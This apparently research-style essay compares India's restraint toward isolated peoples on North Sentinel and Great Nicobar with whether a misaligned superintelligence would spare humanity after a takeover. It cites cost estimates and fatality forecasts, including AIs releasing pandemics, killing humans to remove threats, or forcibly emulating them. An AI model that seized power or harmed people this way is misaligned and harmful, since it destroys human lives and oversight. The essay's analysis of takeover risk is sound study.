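Timing would be a bigger problem for the AIs than it is for India. The Indian police can arrest a trespasser afterwards because he has usually done little harm by then. An AI that had started a rapid industrial expansion might ruin Earth's climate before the other AIs could stop it, and punishing it wouldn't bring back the people who died. The AIs would therefore have to prevent breaches by inspecting one another's plans or code before anything gets built.

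AIs that agreed to protect humans would also have to draw the boundary in the right place. India's 1957 notice protected the island and none of the water around it, although the Sentinelese live partly on fish. An agreement that protected cities and farmland but not the atmosphere or the sunlight would have the same fault, with much worse effects. The parties could also amend the agreement. If the AIs that cared about humans lost influence, the others could legally shrink the protected area, just as the chief commissioner can.

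Such an agreement still seems the best hope the Indian case offers. It requires only some of the AIs to care, provided they are powerful or rich enough to get the others to join before the damage begins.

### An industrial race that nobody can stop

If the AIs can't make or enforce an agreement, caring becomes much less useful. Imagine several of them racing to out-build one another, where the waste heat and pollution from any one would be enough to make Earth uninhabitable. An AI that cares about humans can save them by holding back only if all the others hold back too. If there are *N* AIs, and each of the others holds back with probability *q*, then holding back is worthwhile for this one when

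*vq*^(*N* − 1) > *b*

where *v* is the value it puts on human survival and *b* is again what it gains by going ahead. Take *q* to be 99%, which is generous. With 100 AIs, the chance that all the others hold back is 37%, so the AI has to value human survival nearly three times as much as its gain from building. With 1,000 AIs the chance is about one in 23,000, and it has to value human survival 23,000 times as much. Even an AI that cared a good deal might decide that humanity was doomed anyway and join in.

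The formula assumes that the AIs decide independently. If they all came from one model and reasoned alike, they might nearly all make the same choice, and the chance that they all held back would be much closer to 99%. So a race among near-copies would be less dangerous than one among unrelated AIs, at least if the original model cared about humans at all.

Caring also puts an AI at a disadvantage in a race against rivals. If restraint leaves it 5% smaller after each round of expansion than it would otherwise have been, then after 100 rounds it is about 170 times smaller than a rival that showed no restraint, and it would have little influence over what happened to Earth. An AI with patient goals can avoid this by growing as fast as it can now and acting on its values once it is secure. That works for most values, but not for sparing the humans alive today, who would be dead by then.

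Superintelligent AIs ought to see that such a race is wasteful, and they may well find a way to end it. But they would have to end it early, because the AIs that negotiated a late truce would be the ones that had done best in the race, and few of those would be likely to care about humans.

North Sentinel has never faced anything like this, because one state controls the waters around it. If several navies were fighting over the Andamans and each wanted the island as a base, a ban by any one of them would do little to protect the islanders.

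### An economic model of restraint

A more optimistic argument doesn't depend on AIs caring about humans. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026; first released in November 2025) assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to acquire resources. In the paper's running example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own and produce. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

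Thompson's baseline case assumes that human governments are still strong enough to punish theft. The AI would get *S* from stealing without being punished, *E* from trading and −*P* from stealing and being punished, with *S* > *E* > −*P*. If humans lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, they will punish it, so the AI expects punishment and trades instead. India deals with trespassers in roughly this way. After a takeover, however, humans could not punish anyone, so Thompson drops the assumption and works through three harder cases.

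**Rival AIs.** Several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and humans can move some of their production from one to another. The local AI can take everything at once and gain *S*, but then production leaves and it gets only a small amount *s* in each later period. Or it can skim a moderate amount *T* in every period, little enough that people stay. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measure its patience, so that a gain in the next period is worth *δ* times the same gain now. Skimming is better for the AI if

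*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI skims as long as *δ* is at least 0.5.

If a single AI has no rivals, humans have nowhere to go, but the same inequality applies because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler securely in control of a country has an "encompassing interest" in its output. Thompson accepts that the result could be slavery, but argues that even a slave-owning AI would provide food, health care and education as far as they increased production.

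An AI with only one chance to take anything has no future income to protect, so it would seize whatever it found. Humans respond by producing only enough to live on. A fairly patient AI then pays for zinc that doesn't exist yet. If *I* is what it gets by ignoring humans, and *β* is its patience over the short wait for delivery, it pays when *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. Otherwise it leaves the humans alone with what little they have.

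Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be very patient. Some safety researchers favour training AIs to care only about the short term, to stop them from seeking power. Thompson warns that this could instead make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder.

He describes human welfare as getting worse from each case to the next, but by his own payoffs, people who are paid in advance do better than people who are taxed forever. That result depends on the AI being unable to force anyone to work, which is an odd limit on a being that can otherwise do as it likes with humans.

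The more serious weakness is in the assumption that *s* is smaller than *T*, meaning that the AI gets less after it has robbed the humans than it would by taxing them. Suppose that it could instead clear them off the land and run the mines with its own machines, earning *r* in each later period. Taxing humans would then be the better choice only if

*δ*(*S* − *r*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *r* is larger than *T*, no value of *δ* below 1 satisfies this. With the numbers above and *r* at 8, *δ* would have to be at least 2. Patience therefore doesn't protect humans in this version, and it makes their removal more likely if building the machines requires a large initial investment.

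Thompson's defence, like Salib and Goldstein's, is based on comparative advantage. An AI might leave zinc to humans because it has better uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering. This is plausible while computing power and robots are scarce, but much less so after an industrial expansion.

### Being useful and being left alone

India doesn't tax the Sentinelese, trade with them or expect them ever to be productive, so Thompson's model can't explain why it leaves them alone. The model and the argument from no-contact policies both give reasons to hope that an AI would hold back, but they can't easily support each other because they describe different motives and imply different futures.

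In Thompson's model, humans survive because they are useful. An AI that wanted their output would manage them closely, as a government does its taxpayers, and would have good reason to bring an isolated people into the economy. Brazil's old expeditions did something similar. The model produces something like a no-contact policy only when the AI has one chance to take something, isn't patient enough to pay in advance, and ignores people who have nothing worth stealing. That requires humans to be poor and out of the way, and the model counts only the zinc they produce, not the value of the land and energy they use.

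India's treatment of the Sentinelese shows that a strong state can spare people who are no use to it, which Thompson's model can't show. But India spares them because some people cared enough to make a rule, and because the island hasn't yet been worth much to the state. An AI that cared only about paperclips would lack the first reason.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from humans, which is closer to India's position. Such an AI would have no reason to steal, but its projects might do enormous damage as a side effect. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage, and that they would be willing to offer more as the harm grew. They certainly would, but greater harm would not increase what they could offer, and an AI that wants nothing they have would be hard to bribe. Similarly, the Sentinelese could not prevent the construction of a port by offering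 coconuts.

Competition among AIs also has opposite effects in the two arguments. In Thompson's model it protects humans, because AIs that want human output have to treat people well enough to keep them. In an industrial race it endangers humans, because they use land and energy that the AIs are competing for. The protective effect might well be stronger early on, when AIs still depended on human workers. As machines took over the work, humans would have less and less to sell, while the land and energy they used would remain as valuable to the AIs as before.

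## Great Nicobar: an isolated people on land the state wants

India gives up very little by leaving North Sentinel alone. Great Nicobar is in the same island territory and under the same 1956 regulation on tribal land, but the government wants to build a port, an airport, a power plant and a town there. Comparing the two islands gives a rough idea of what happens to a state's restraint when the land becomes valuable.

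### The Shompen and the project

Great Nicobar is India's southernmost island, close to the western end of the Malacca Strait, one of the busiest shipping routes in the world. LatestLY's *Great Nicobar Project* puts its Indigenous population at about 237 Shompen, who hunt and gather, and 1,094 Nicobarese, who live on the coast and mostly fish. Survival International describes the Shompen as mostly uncontacted. Many of the island's other inhabitants are settlers. The government began moving former soldiers' families there from the mainland in 1969.

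The usual estimate of the project's cost is 810 billion rupees (81,000 crore), or about $8.6 billion. Other estimates range from 720 billion to around 1 trillion rupees. The port, at Galathea Bay, would have a capacity of 14.2 million standard containers. In June 2026 the government approved the airport, which will serve civilians and the navy and should take five years to build.

The environmental writer Pankaj Sekhsaria, a critic of the project, says it would bring in about 350,000 people. About 7,000 people live on the island now, according to Onmanorama's *Manorama Hortus* (2026), which reports his talk. By these figures, the project would bring about 50 newcomers for each current inhabitant and nearly 1,500 for each Shompen.

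The project needs 166.1 square kilometres, or 18% of the island. According to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, 84.1 square kilometres of this land lie within the tribal reserve, which covers 751 square kilometres. Settlers have used 11 of those 84 since 1972. The government is removing the other 73 from the reserve and adding 77 elsewhere, so the reserve's official area grows by nearly four square kilometres.

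India can do this without repealing the 1956 regulation, which already lets officials redraw a reserve. Critics argue in a letter on Countercurrents (2024) that this use of the power destroys the basis of the regulation. They also say that the land being removed from and added to the reserve doesn't match the land the two peoples use, and that the administration approved the project without knowing how they use it. In Brazil, FUNAI's team at Massaco recorded camps and paths before anyone drew a boundary. The Indian government seems instead to have started with the area it wanted and then looked for a similar amount of land to give back.

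A Press Information Bureau briefing says the project will take 1.82% of "island forest cover", which is also misleading. The project needs about 131 square kilometres of forest land, or 14% of Great Nicobar's whole area. For that to be 1.82% of the forest, the forest would have to cover some 7,200 square kilometres, nearly eight times the size of the island, so the figure presumably refers to the entire archipelago.

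### The government's case

The government argues that the island's position makes it too important to leave undeveloped. From there India could watch shipping through the Malacca Strait and counter China's growing presence in the Indian Ocean. Indian Defense News' *Government Approves ₹13,000-Crore Great Nicobar Airport, Shelves INS Baaz Expansion* (2026) adds the commercial reason that India now relies on foreign ports such as Singapore and Colombo to transfer containers between ships. Some critics say the government is presenting a business venture as a matter of defence. Defence ministry sources called this "geographical illiteracy" and said strategy includes a lasting civilian presence, according to NDTV Profit's *'Geographic Illiteracy'*.

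The government also promises not to displace any Shompen, and says a committee of senior officials and anthropologists has ensured that the project won't harm them. It has attached 42 conditions to the environmental clearance. Lokmat Times reports that the government maintains the plans follow its 2015 policy on the Shompen.

These promises have some substance. The government chose a new site for the airport instead of lengthening the runway at the existing naval base. Officials said that a longer runway could have done more harm to tribal settlements and forests, but also that the terrain made it impractical, so it is unclear how much the settlements affected the decision. Still, a government with no regard for the islanders would have had little reason to mention them or to offer any land in exchange.

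Disease is a greater danger to the Shompen than displacement. Once several hundred thousand people lived on the island, the Shompen could suffer epidemics, as the Arara did in Brazil, even if they were never moved.

In February 2024, 39 genocide scholars wrote to India's president that the project would be a death sentence for the Shompen, because even limited contact with the newcomers would make their population collapse. The size of the danger is hard to estimate. The Amazonian model by Walker and colleagues gives a death rate of about 10% for an epidemic in the first year of contact, at 2015 levels, which would mean about 24 deaths among 237 people. That would be a terrible loss but not an extinction. However, more epidemics would probably follow, and the Shompen would be losing forest at the same time. Collapse is a serious risk, but the scholars were more certain of it than the evidence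 allows.

Their use of the word "genocide" is also open to dispute, since the 1948 Genocide Convention requires intent to destroy a group and India's aim is to build a port. The lack of such intent makes the case more relevant to AI, because an unaligned AI that ruined Earth through industrial expansion would not need to intend anyone's death either.

### How the government obtained consent

India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 requires officials to settle forest peoples' claims before handing over forest for a project. Village assemblies then have to agree. On Great Nicobar this took less than a month. The administration set up the committee that reviews such claims on 26 July 2022, three village assemblies approved the transfer on 12 August, and on 18 August an official certified that all forest rights on the island had been settled.

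The three assemblies were in settler villages. A petition now before the Calcutta High Court alleges that the administration has settled no forest-rights claims on the island. The Indian Express' *Forest Rights and the Great Nicobar Mega-Project* lists the petition's other charges, including that the review committee had one Nicobarese member when the rules require at least two of its three members to come from recognised tribes.

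Barnabas Manju, the chairman of the islands' tribal council, signed a statement that he had no objection. He withdrew it in November 2022, saying that nobody had properly explained what it would mean. When reporters from Newslaundry (2025) visited him, they sat in the dark with the curtains closed because the police and the Intelligence Bureau were following them.

Nobody could have safely asked the Shompen for consent. According to the petition, described in Vajiram and Ravi's *Great Nicobar Project Faces Forest Rights Challenge Over Tribal Consent*, a government welfare body consented for them. If the petition is right, one part of the state asked for permission and another part gave it, whereas on North Sentinel, India treats the islanders' avoidance of outsiders as a refusal.

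### The case in court

Meena Gupta, a retired senior civil servant, filed the petition in 2024. The government objected that she lived in Hyderabad, that the tribes had not authorised her to act for them, and that an environmental court, the National Green Tribunal, had already cleared the project. On 6 May 2026 the High Court rejected these objections. It found that the tribunal had dealt with a completely different matter, according to Mongabay India's *High court bench to hear PILs challenging Great Nicobar clearance* (2026). According to *Great Nicobar Project* (Das, 2026), the judges added that a project is not beyond judicial review merely because it involves huge expenditure.

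The government appealed to the Supreme Court, calling the project "of great national importance". On 5 October 2026 the Court declined to intervene and asked the High Court to try to hear all the connected cases on 25 and 26 November. It did not rule on whether the project is legal.

At the hearing, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the Shompen should join the mainstream, as the Great Andamanese had, or keep their separate identity, and said that the constitution protects the preservation of culture. The attorney general replied that he had been speaking of people who had already integrated, as The Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Leaves Great Nicobar Project Petitions To Calcutta High Court* reports. He didn't say how the Shompen would avoid integrating with 350,000 neighbours.

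Four Nicobarese had meanwhile applied to join Gupta's case. Hindustan Times' *Nicobarese tribal leaders ‘not necessary or proper parties’ in Great Nicobar* (2026) reported on 30 October that the Tribal Affairs Ministry opposed them, arguing that they had come too late, had failed to use the official procedure for claims, and were not necessary to the case. Lateness is an ordinary legal argument, but the government had already objected to Gupta partly because she did not represent the tribes, and was now objecting to members of one of those tribes. Together, the two objections would leave very few people able to sue.

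By early December, the press had reported no ruling from the November hearing. The High Court could still find that the government never obtained valid consent. Indian courts sometimes stop projects on that ground. On 18 November the Supreme Court cancelled the acquisition of land for a cement company's mine in Odisha because the state government had gone ahead after village assemblies rejected it. Down To Earth's *‘Not even paper consent’* notes that the state government may start again if it follows the law. That case fell under a different statute and concerned a private company's mine, so it is weak evidence of what a court would do about a port and a naval airfield that the government considers vital.

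### Nickel on Halmahera

Halmahera, an island in eastern Indonesia, is a useful comparison for judging whether Great Nicobar is exceptional. Survival International estimates that 500 Hongana Manyawa live there without contact, in forest that lies over nickel, a metal used in stainless steel and electric-car batteries. They put up barriers at the edges of their territory to warn strangers away. They are part of a larger people, and some of their relatives live among outsiders.

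Mining companies are digging up the forest with the government's backing. Survival International says the companies have known about the uncontacted Hongana Manyawa for at least a dozen years but have ignored or denied their presence. Genocide scholars have also warned about this case. Resistance has had some effect. One major partner has pulled out, and some Indonesian politicians have spoken against the mining.

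The mining on Halmahera fits the idea that restraint fails where the land is valuable, but legal protection there is also weak. Survival International finds such protection generally weaker in Asia and the Pacific than in South America, and Indonesia has nothing like India's ban around North Sentinel. The mining might have gone ahead even for a much less valuable metal. Halmahera therefore shows that valuable land and weak law are a bad combination, but not how much each matters.

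Brazil is a better test of whether laws protect isolated peoples, because its protections are among the strongest. Survival International counts at least 28 uncontacted groups there, more than a fifth of the country's total, whose existence is threatened by government-sponsored dams, roads, railways and other projects. Ecuador, which also has strong laws, has kept pumping oil near an isolated people in defiance of a court order.

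### How far the value of the land explains the difference

North Sentinel and Great Nicobar differ in more than their value to the state. The Sentinelese shoot at almost everyone who lands, and they are famous, so harming them would embarrass India abroad. No outsiders live on their island. Great Nicobar has had settlers for more than half a century and a naval air station since 2012, and some Shompen have dealt with outsiders. Even if the government had never wanted a port there, it might have protected the Shompen less strictly than the Sentinelese.

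For decades the government kept about four fifths of Great Nicobar as a tribal reserve. The regulation is still in force and the island's location beside the strait hasn't changed, but trade and rivalry with China made that location more valuable, and the government decided to use it. Comparing the island with its own past avoids most of the differences between islands, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. The present government may be keener on large projects than earlier ones were. Settlers have also used 11 square kilometres since 1972, so the reserve wasn't completely safe even when the location was less valuable.

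A government can weigh a container port's income against the risk to a people, and may be able to build the port elsewhere. It is usually less willing to compromise when its motive is strategic, and judges are more reluctant to overrule it on security. An AI that had rivals, or that feared humans might build another AI to oppose it, could also have a security motive, even if it had little use for Earth's raw materials.

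The evidence suggests that human restraint tends to weaken as the land becomes more valuable, but it doesn't show that restraint always disappears once the land is valuable enough. India hasn't built the port yet, and its courts may still stop it.

A simple model shows what the two islands can tell us about the strength of the motive. Suppose that a state leaves a people alone whenever

*v* > *b*

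where *v* is the value it puts on leaving them alone and *b* is what it gives up by doing so. On North Sentinel *b* is close to zero, so India's restraint there shows only that *v* is more than almost nothing. Great Nicobar sets an upper limit. If the government knows the danger and goes ahead, then *v* is less than what it expects to gain. Nobody has a reliable figure for that gain, but the project's entire cost is under 0.3% of what India's economy produces in a year. If the gain is of roughly the same size, India's regard for the Shompen gave way to something that is small compared with its total wealth.

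The government would reject this description, because it denies that it is trading the Shompen for a port and says they will come to no harm. Many officials may sincerely believe this. If so, the value of the land influenced them mainly by making them accept poor evidence that the Shompen would be safe, rather than by outweighing their concern. A superintelligence would be less likely to fool itself in this way.

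The slight caring that Christiano and Soares discussed is a far weaker motive than one that gives way over a fraction of a percent, so how much an AI would have to give up to spare humans would matter even more. Earth is like North Sentinel in being a tiny part of what a spacefaring AI could eventually reach, but its location is like Great Nicobar's, because the AI's first factories, power plants and launch sites would all be here. It is unclear which similarity would matter more to a superintelligence deciding what to build and where.

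## What it would cost a superintelligence to leave Earth alone

India kept most of Great Nicobar as a tribal reserve for decades, until the island's location became more valuable. Earth, by contrast, would become less important to a superintelligence as the AI spread through space. Most estimates of what a superintelligence would give up by letting humanity survive concern that later period, and they are extremely low.

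### Earth's share of the sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. Earth would go dark unless the AI left a gap. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, estimated how much energy the AI would give up by leaving one.

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d*. The disc has an area of π*R*², and at that distance the Sun's light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth therefore intercepts a share of

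π*R*²/(4π*d*²) = *R*²/(4*d*²)

With *R* at 6,371 kilometres and *d* at 149.6 million kilometres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that left the gap would lose that share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion.

A gap might not keep Earth habitable, because the collectors would give off heat. Peters (2025) calculated in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that life on Earth could persist only if a shell of solar panels lay outside Earth's orbit. Even then, a complete shell would warm Earth by 140 degrees Celsius, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also describes a partial shell, about twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, that would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than three degrees. The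 4% figure is based on how much material the solar system offers, so it isn't an estimate of what an AI would have to give up to spare Earth. But to keep Earth habitable, an AI with a complete shell would have to cool the planet or send the shell's waste heat elsewhere, which could take many times more resources than leaving the gap.

Keeping people alive would take far fewer resources than keeping Earth as it is. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Modern life takes more than that, and in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that all of current civilisation uses one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources.

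### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky was answering people who want AI developed as fast as possible and who say that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. He replied that an AI that left the gap would have slightly less of everything else it wanted, so it would do this only if it cared about something on Earth. He was not arguing that $77 is too much to ask. Arnault could easily spend that on a cookie "if he wanted to", but being rich doesn't make him want to. He also has so many other ways to spend the money that, if he spent it at random $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, probably without ever buying a given item.

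Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's essay disliked the example. One noted that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so a guess that he would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right. Another said that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which people grant more readily than a random gift. A third imagined a distant descendant of today's models explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, every earlier generation of AIs would want one too, and that humans had done little to preserve chimpanzees.

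Humans differ from most things an AI could use its resources for because they already exist. The AI has to respond to them somehow, even if only by ignoring them, but it never has to think about most of the two billion possible uses of its resources. This makes it more likely to consider sparing humans, though it may still decide not to.

Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that an AI with no wish to spare humans will not give up even a little to do so. Having less to give up only reduces how strong that wish has to be. India's ban around North Sentinel similarly needed a few officials who cared.

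Yudkowsky also has to show that an AI would want all the sunlight rather than a few power stations' worth. He argues that companies make more money from AIs that push hard at difficult problems, so a company that built an easygoing AI would then build one that pushed harder. He adds that an easygoing AI might find it easiest to build a successor that wasn't easygoing, and that an AI with a hundred goals would want all the sunlight if more energy always helped with even one of them.

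Against this, one commenter pointed to AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players but often gives up points near the end of a game because it was built to win, by any margin. So a very capable system can disregard whatever doesn't affect its goal. This is only weakly reassuring, because an AI that didn't need the last of the sunlight might equally disregard the effects of blocking it.

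### Shares of land and shares of light

North Sentinel covers about 60 of India's 3.29 million square kilometres, or 2 parts in 100,000. That is some 40,000 times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, so India might seem to be giving up far more for the Sentinelese than an AI would for humanity.

But the two shares measure different things. Equal areas of a shell around the Sun collect equal power, so losing a given share of the light means losing the same share of the power. Land varies enormously in value. The site of the Great Nicobar project is less than three times the size of North Sentinel, and both are negligible parts of India by area, but the government badly wants the project site and has hardly any use for North Sentinel.

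One of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested that Earth's share of the total mass of the solar system's planets is probably no larger than national parks' share of Earth's land. Another replied that the comparison fails if the land is weighted by what it could produce, since governments tend to put parks where little else would be profitable.

Earth's share of the sun's light is a better measure of what an AI would give up by leaving Earth alone than North Sentinel's area is of what India gives up by leaving the island alone. But it leaves out Earth's metals, its existing factories and when the AI would need them.

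### The cost of delay

Christiano expected the by-products of rapid industry to wreck Earth's climate well before an AI had enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, so he thought the sphere was the wrong basis for estimating what the AI would lose by sparing humanity. The AI could prevent the damage by building more slowly or in other places, so it would mainly lose time. In 2023 he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity than by sparing it.

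Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025). He thinks keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Either way, he expects the loss to be well under a billionth of what the AI will eventually have.

Delay costs something because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are receding, and each year a few of them pass out of reach for good, even for a ship at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region still within reach has a radius *r* of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Since volume goes with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

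3/*r* = 3/16,500,000,000

or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. In absolute terms, that is about three galaxies a year. The share is almost the same for slower ships, down to 2% of the speed of light.

These figures support Greenblatt's estimate. An AI would lose about a fifth of a billionth of what it could reach if it delayed by a year, and a full billionth if it delayed by five and a half years.

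A billionth and a trillionth are very different amounts of caring. Waiting two days would use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, and waiting a month would use about 15 trillionths. An AI willing to give up at most a trillionth for humans would therefore not wait a month for them, so the trillionth that Soares and Christiano discussed might not be enough.

Ord, writing about human settlement of space, concluded that there is no reason to rush. A year spent making the ships faster would be worthwhile if it raised their speed by even one part in 5 billion. An AI might reason the same way and take its time for its own purposes, in which case it would have waited for some of the time needed to protect humans anyway.

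Greenblatt also considers ways to keep humans alive that take fewer resources. Preserving Earth as a habitat takes the most, though he still puts it below a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI could instead boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. Or it could scan their brains and run them as computer emulations, which he thinks might take around a trillionth, or less.

In a forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter doubted that keeping people physically alive would take only a thousand times the resources of storing scans of them. Greenblatt answered that the resources needed to feed and house people over the long run are negligible, and would be even if people were given a whole star. Most of the burden comes at the start, when the AI has to wait while it gathers people up, which it would also have to do to scan them.

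The options that would require few resources from a superintelligence are very different from a no-contact policy. If FUNAI moved the people of Massaco into a shelter and then cleared the forest, it would be keeping them alive but not leaving them alone.

### When Earth is all the AI has

An AI that had just taken over would have to use Earth's mines, factories and power plants to build whatever it sent into space. Sparing Earth might therefore mean giving up a large share of its resources for a time, even if the total loss were tiny compared with what it controlled a billion years later.

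Heat alone would eventually make fast growth on Earth deadly. By Ord's figures, humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, and Earth intercepts around 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Nearly all the power that industry uses ends up as heat. If an AI's industry started at humanity's present level and doubled seven times, it would release less than 1% as much heat as the sunlight brings. After ten doublings it would release 6%, enough to warm the planet by several degrees, and after 14 it would roughly equal the sunlight. Pollution and strip mining could do great harm sooner. The AI could therefore grow at full speed for a while without its heat killing anyone, but it would then have to slow down, move its industry off the planet or let people die.

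Greenblatt describes two ways the AI could keep humans alive. It could expand on Earth until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He thinks this would probably take less than a month if AI progress was fast. Or it could leave Earth habitable and do more of its expansion in space, which he expects would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. A commenter thought that starting from the Moon and Mercury might cause delays that are harder to avoid. But even a three-year delay would mean losing only about half a billionth of the reachable universe.

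That is the price for an AI that is perfectly patient. Suppose instead that it values each year at 95% of the year before. Putting everything off by a month then costs it

1 − 0.95^(1/12) = 0.4%

of all the value it expects, which is some 280 million times what the same month costs in galaxies. An economist would consider a discount rate of 5% quite ordinary. To bring the cost of a month below one part in a million, the AI would have to discount the future by about a thousandth of one percent a year or less.

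Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI might not wait. He adds that such an AI would be less interested in taking over, since much of the gain lies far in the future, and more willing to make a deal with humans. That lowers the chance of facing an impatient AI after a takeover, but it doesn't help if one takes over anyway.

Rivals would have much the same effect as impatience. In an industrial race like the one discussed for North Sentinel, an AI that delayed by a few days could lose a large part of its eventual share, although the AIs together would lose almost nothing. In 2023, Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

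Sparing humans could also be risky for the AI. If leaving them alive raised its chance of losing power by one in a million, it would expect to lose a millionth of everything, or about 5,500 times what it would lose from a year's delay. The Sentinelese pose no such threat to India. Christiano argued that a very powerful AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans and bring the danger below one in a billion. A weaker AI could not be so sure, and might find it safer to kill most people during the takeover.

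### A billionth of the universe is still a lot of galaxies

One commenter accepted Greenblatt's arithmetic but rejected his conclusion. Suppose that preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy that the AI could have settled later. The galaxy may be only a billionth of the total, but it holds a hundred billion stars that the AI could use. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a universe with humans in it might still prefer one more galaxy of whatever it liked best.

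By Ord's count the objection is even a little too generous, since a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies.

Greenblatt replied that the commenter was describing a slight *preference*, and that he meant something else. By slight caring he means a willingness to devote perhaps a billionth of one's resources to something, even after learning how much a billionth would buy. In symbols, if *c* is the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing humans, and *f* is the share it is willing to spend on them, it spares them when

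*f* > *c*

An AI that compares absolute amounts follows another rule. If it puts a value *h* on humanity and *g* on each galaxy, and sparing humanity costs it *n* galaxies, it spares humanity when

*h* > *ng*

The second rule doesn't depend on the total number of galaxies, so the vastness of space doesn't make an AI that follows it more likely to spare humans. The AI would spare humanity only if it valued humanity more than the three galaxies it would lose through a year's delay.

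Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would give no special weight to the humans using some of it. But he says people often don't care only about that. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or kill aliens for their land when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. The commenter replied that dividing concern among several values suits humans, and minds made up of many competing parts, but fits poorly with an agent produced by reinforcement learning. The exchange ended there, and neither of them had experimental evidence.

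The reply works, but only for an agent with a rather specific motive. Christiano already assumed an agent that follows the first rule when he defined kindness as a fraction of an agent's resources. His evidence that minds acquire incidental drives toward kindness doesn't show that those drives will take this form. States don't reliably behave this way either, as India's decision to build on Great Nicobar suggests.

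### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths

Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs take over, and expects about half of the people then alive to die. By extinction he means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will in ways they would consider as bad as dying, which includes forced emulation unless they would accept it on reflection. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

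He starts with industrial expansion, which he assumes would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. He gives 85% to the AI having at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether because it cares slightly itself or because somebody else would pay it. If the motive exists, he gives about 20% to its not being enough, for three possible reasons: the AI may be impatient, it may be in a race, or it may simply never get round to so minor a priority. Human organisations are notoriously bad at tiny tasks unrelated to their main work. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is then

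0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%.

He then makes two adjustments. First, he puts a 30% chance on the AI having a much stronger motive to spare humanity, enough to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it. Such a motive would override most of the obstacles, and this possibility lowers the 20% to about 15%. Second, the AI might not want a fast industrial expansion at all. After both adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Allowing for smaller disasters, he expects it to kill about 30% of people on average.

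An AI might also actively want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to killing them. Training might give it odd preferences about humans because they appear so often in its data. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably drop such specific preferences, and estimates a 4% chance that this kind of AI causes extinction and an 8% chance that it causes many deaths.

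The last cause is the takeover itself. An AI might release a pandemic to weaken resistance, or several AIs might try and fail before one succeeded. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. A commenter thought this estimate was too low, because an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles and rival AIs, and releasing a virus would remove those threats. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill a small part of the population, and that mass killing could provoke a response the AI would rather avoid.

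Treating the three causes as independent gives a chance of extinction of

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 22%

and Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 51%

or about half. He doesn't think the exact figure should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible for humanity even if everybody lived through it.

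### Levin's estimate and others

In a 2026 counter-estimate, John Clark Levin, who writes about the future of AI, expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles will kill half the passengers. Levin thinks an AI's power and intentions would also have to fall in a narrow range for it to kill half of humanity.

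He adds that people would fight back while the oceans boiled, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and supply chains limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise very fast.

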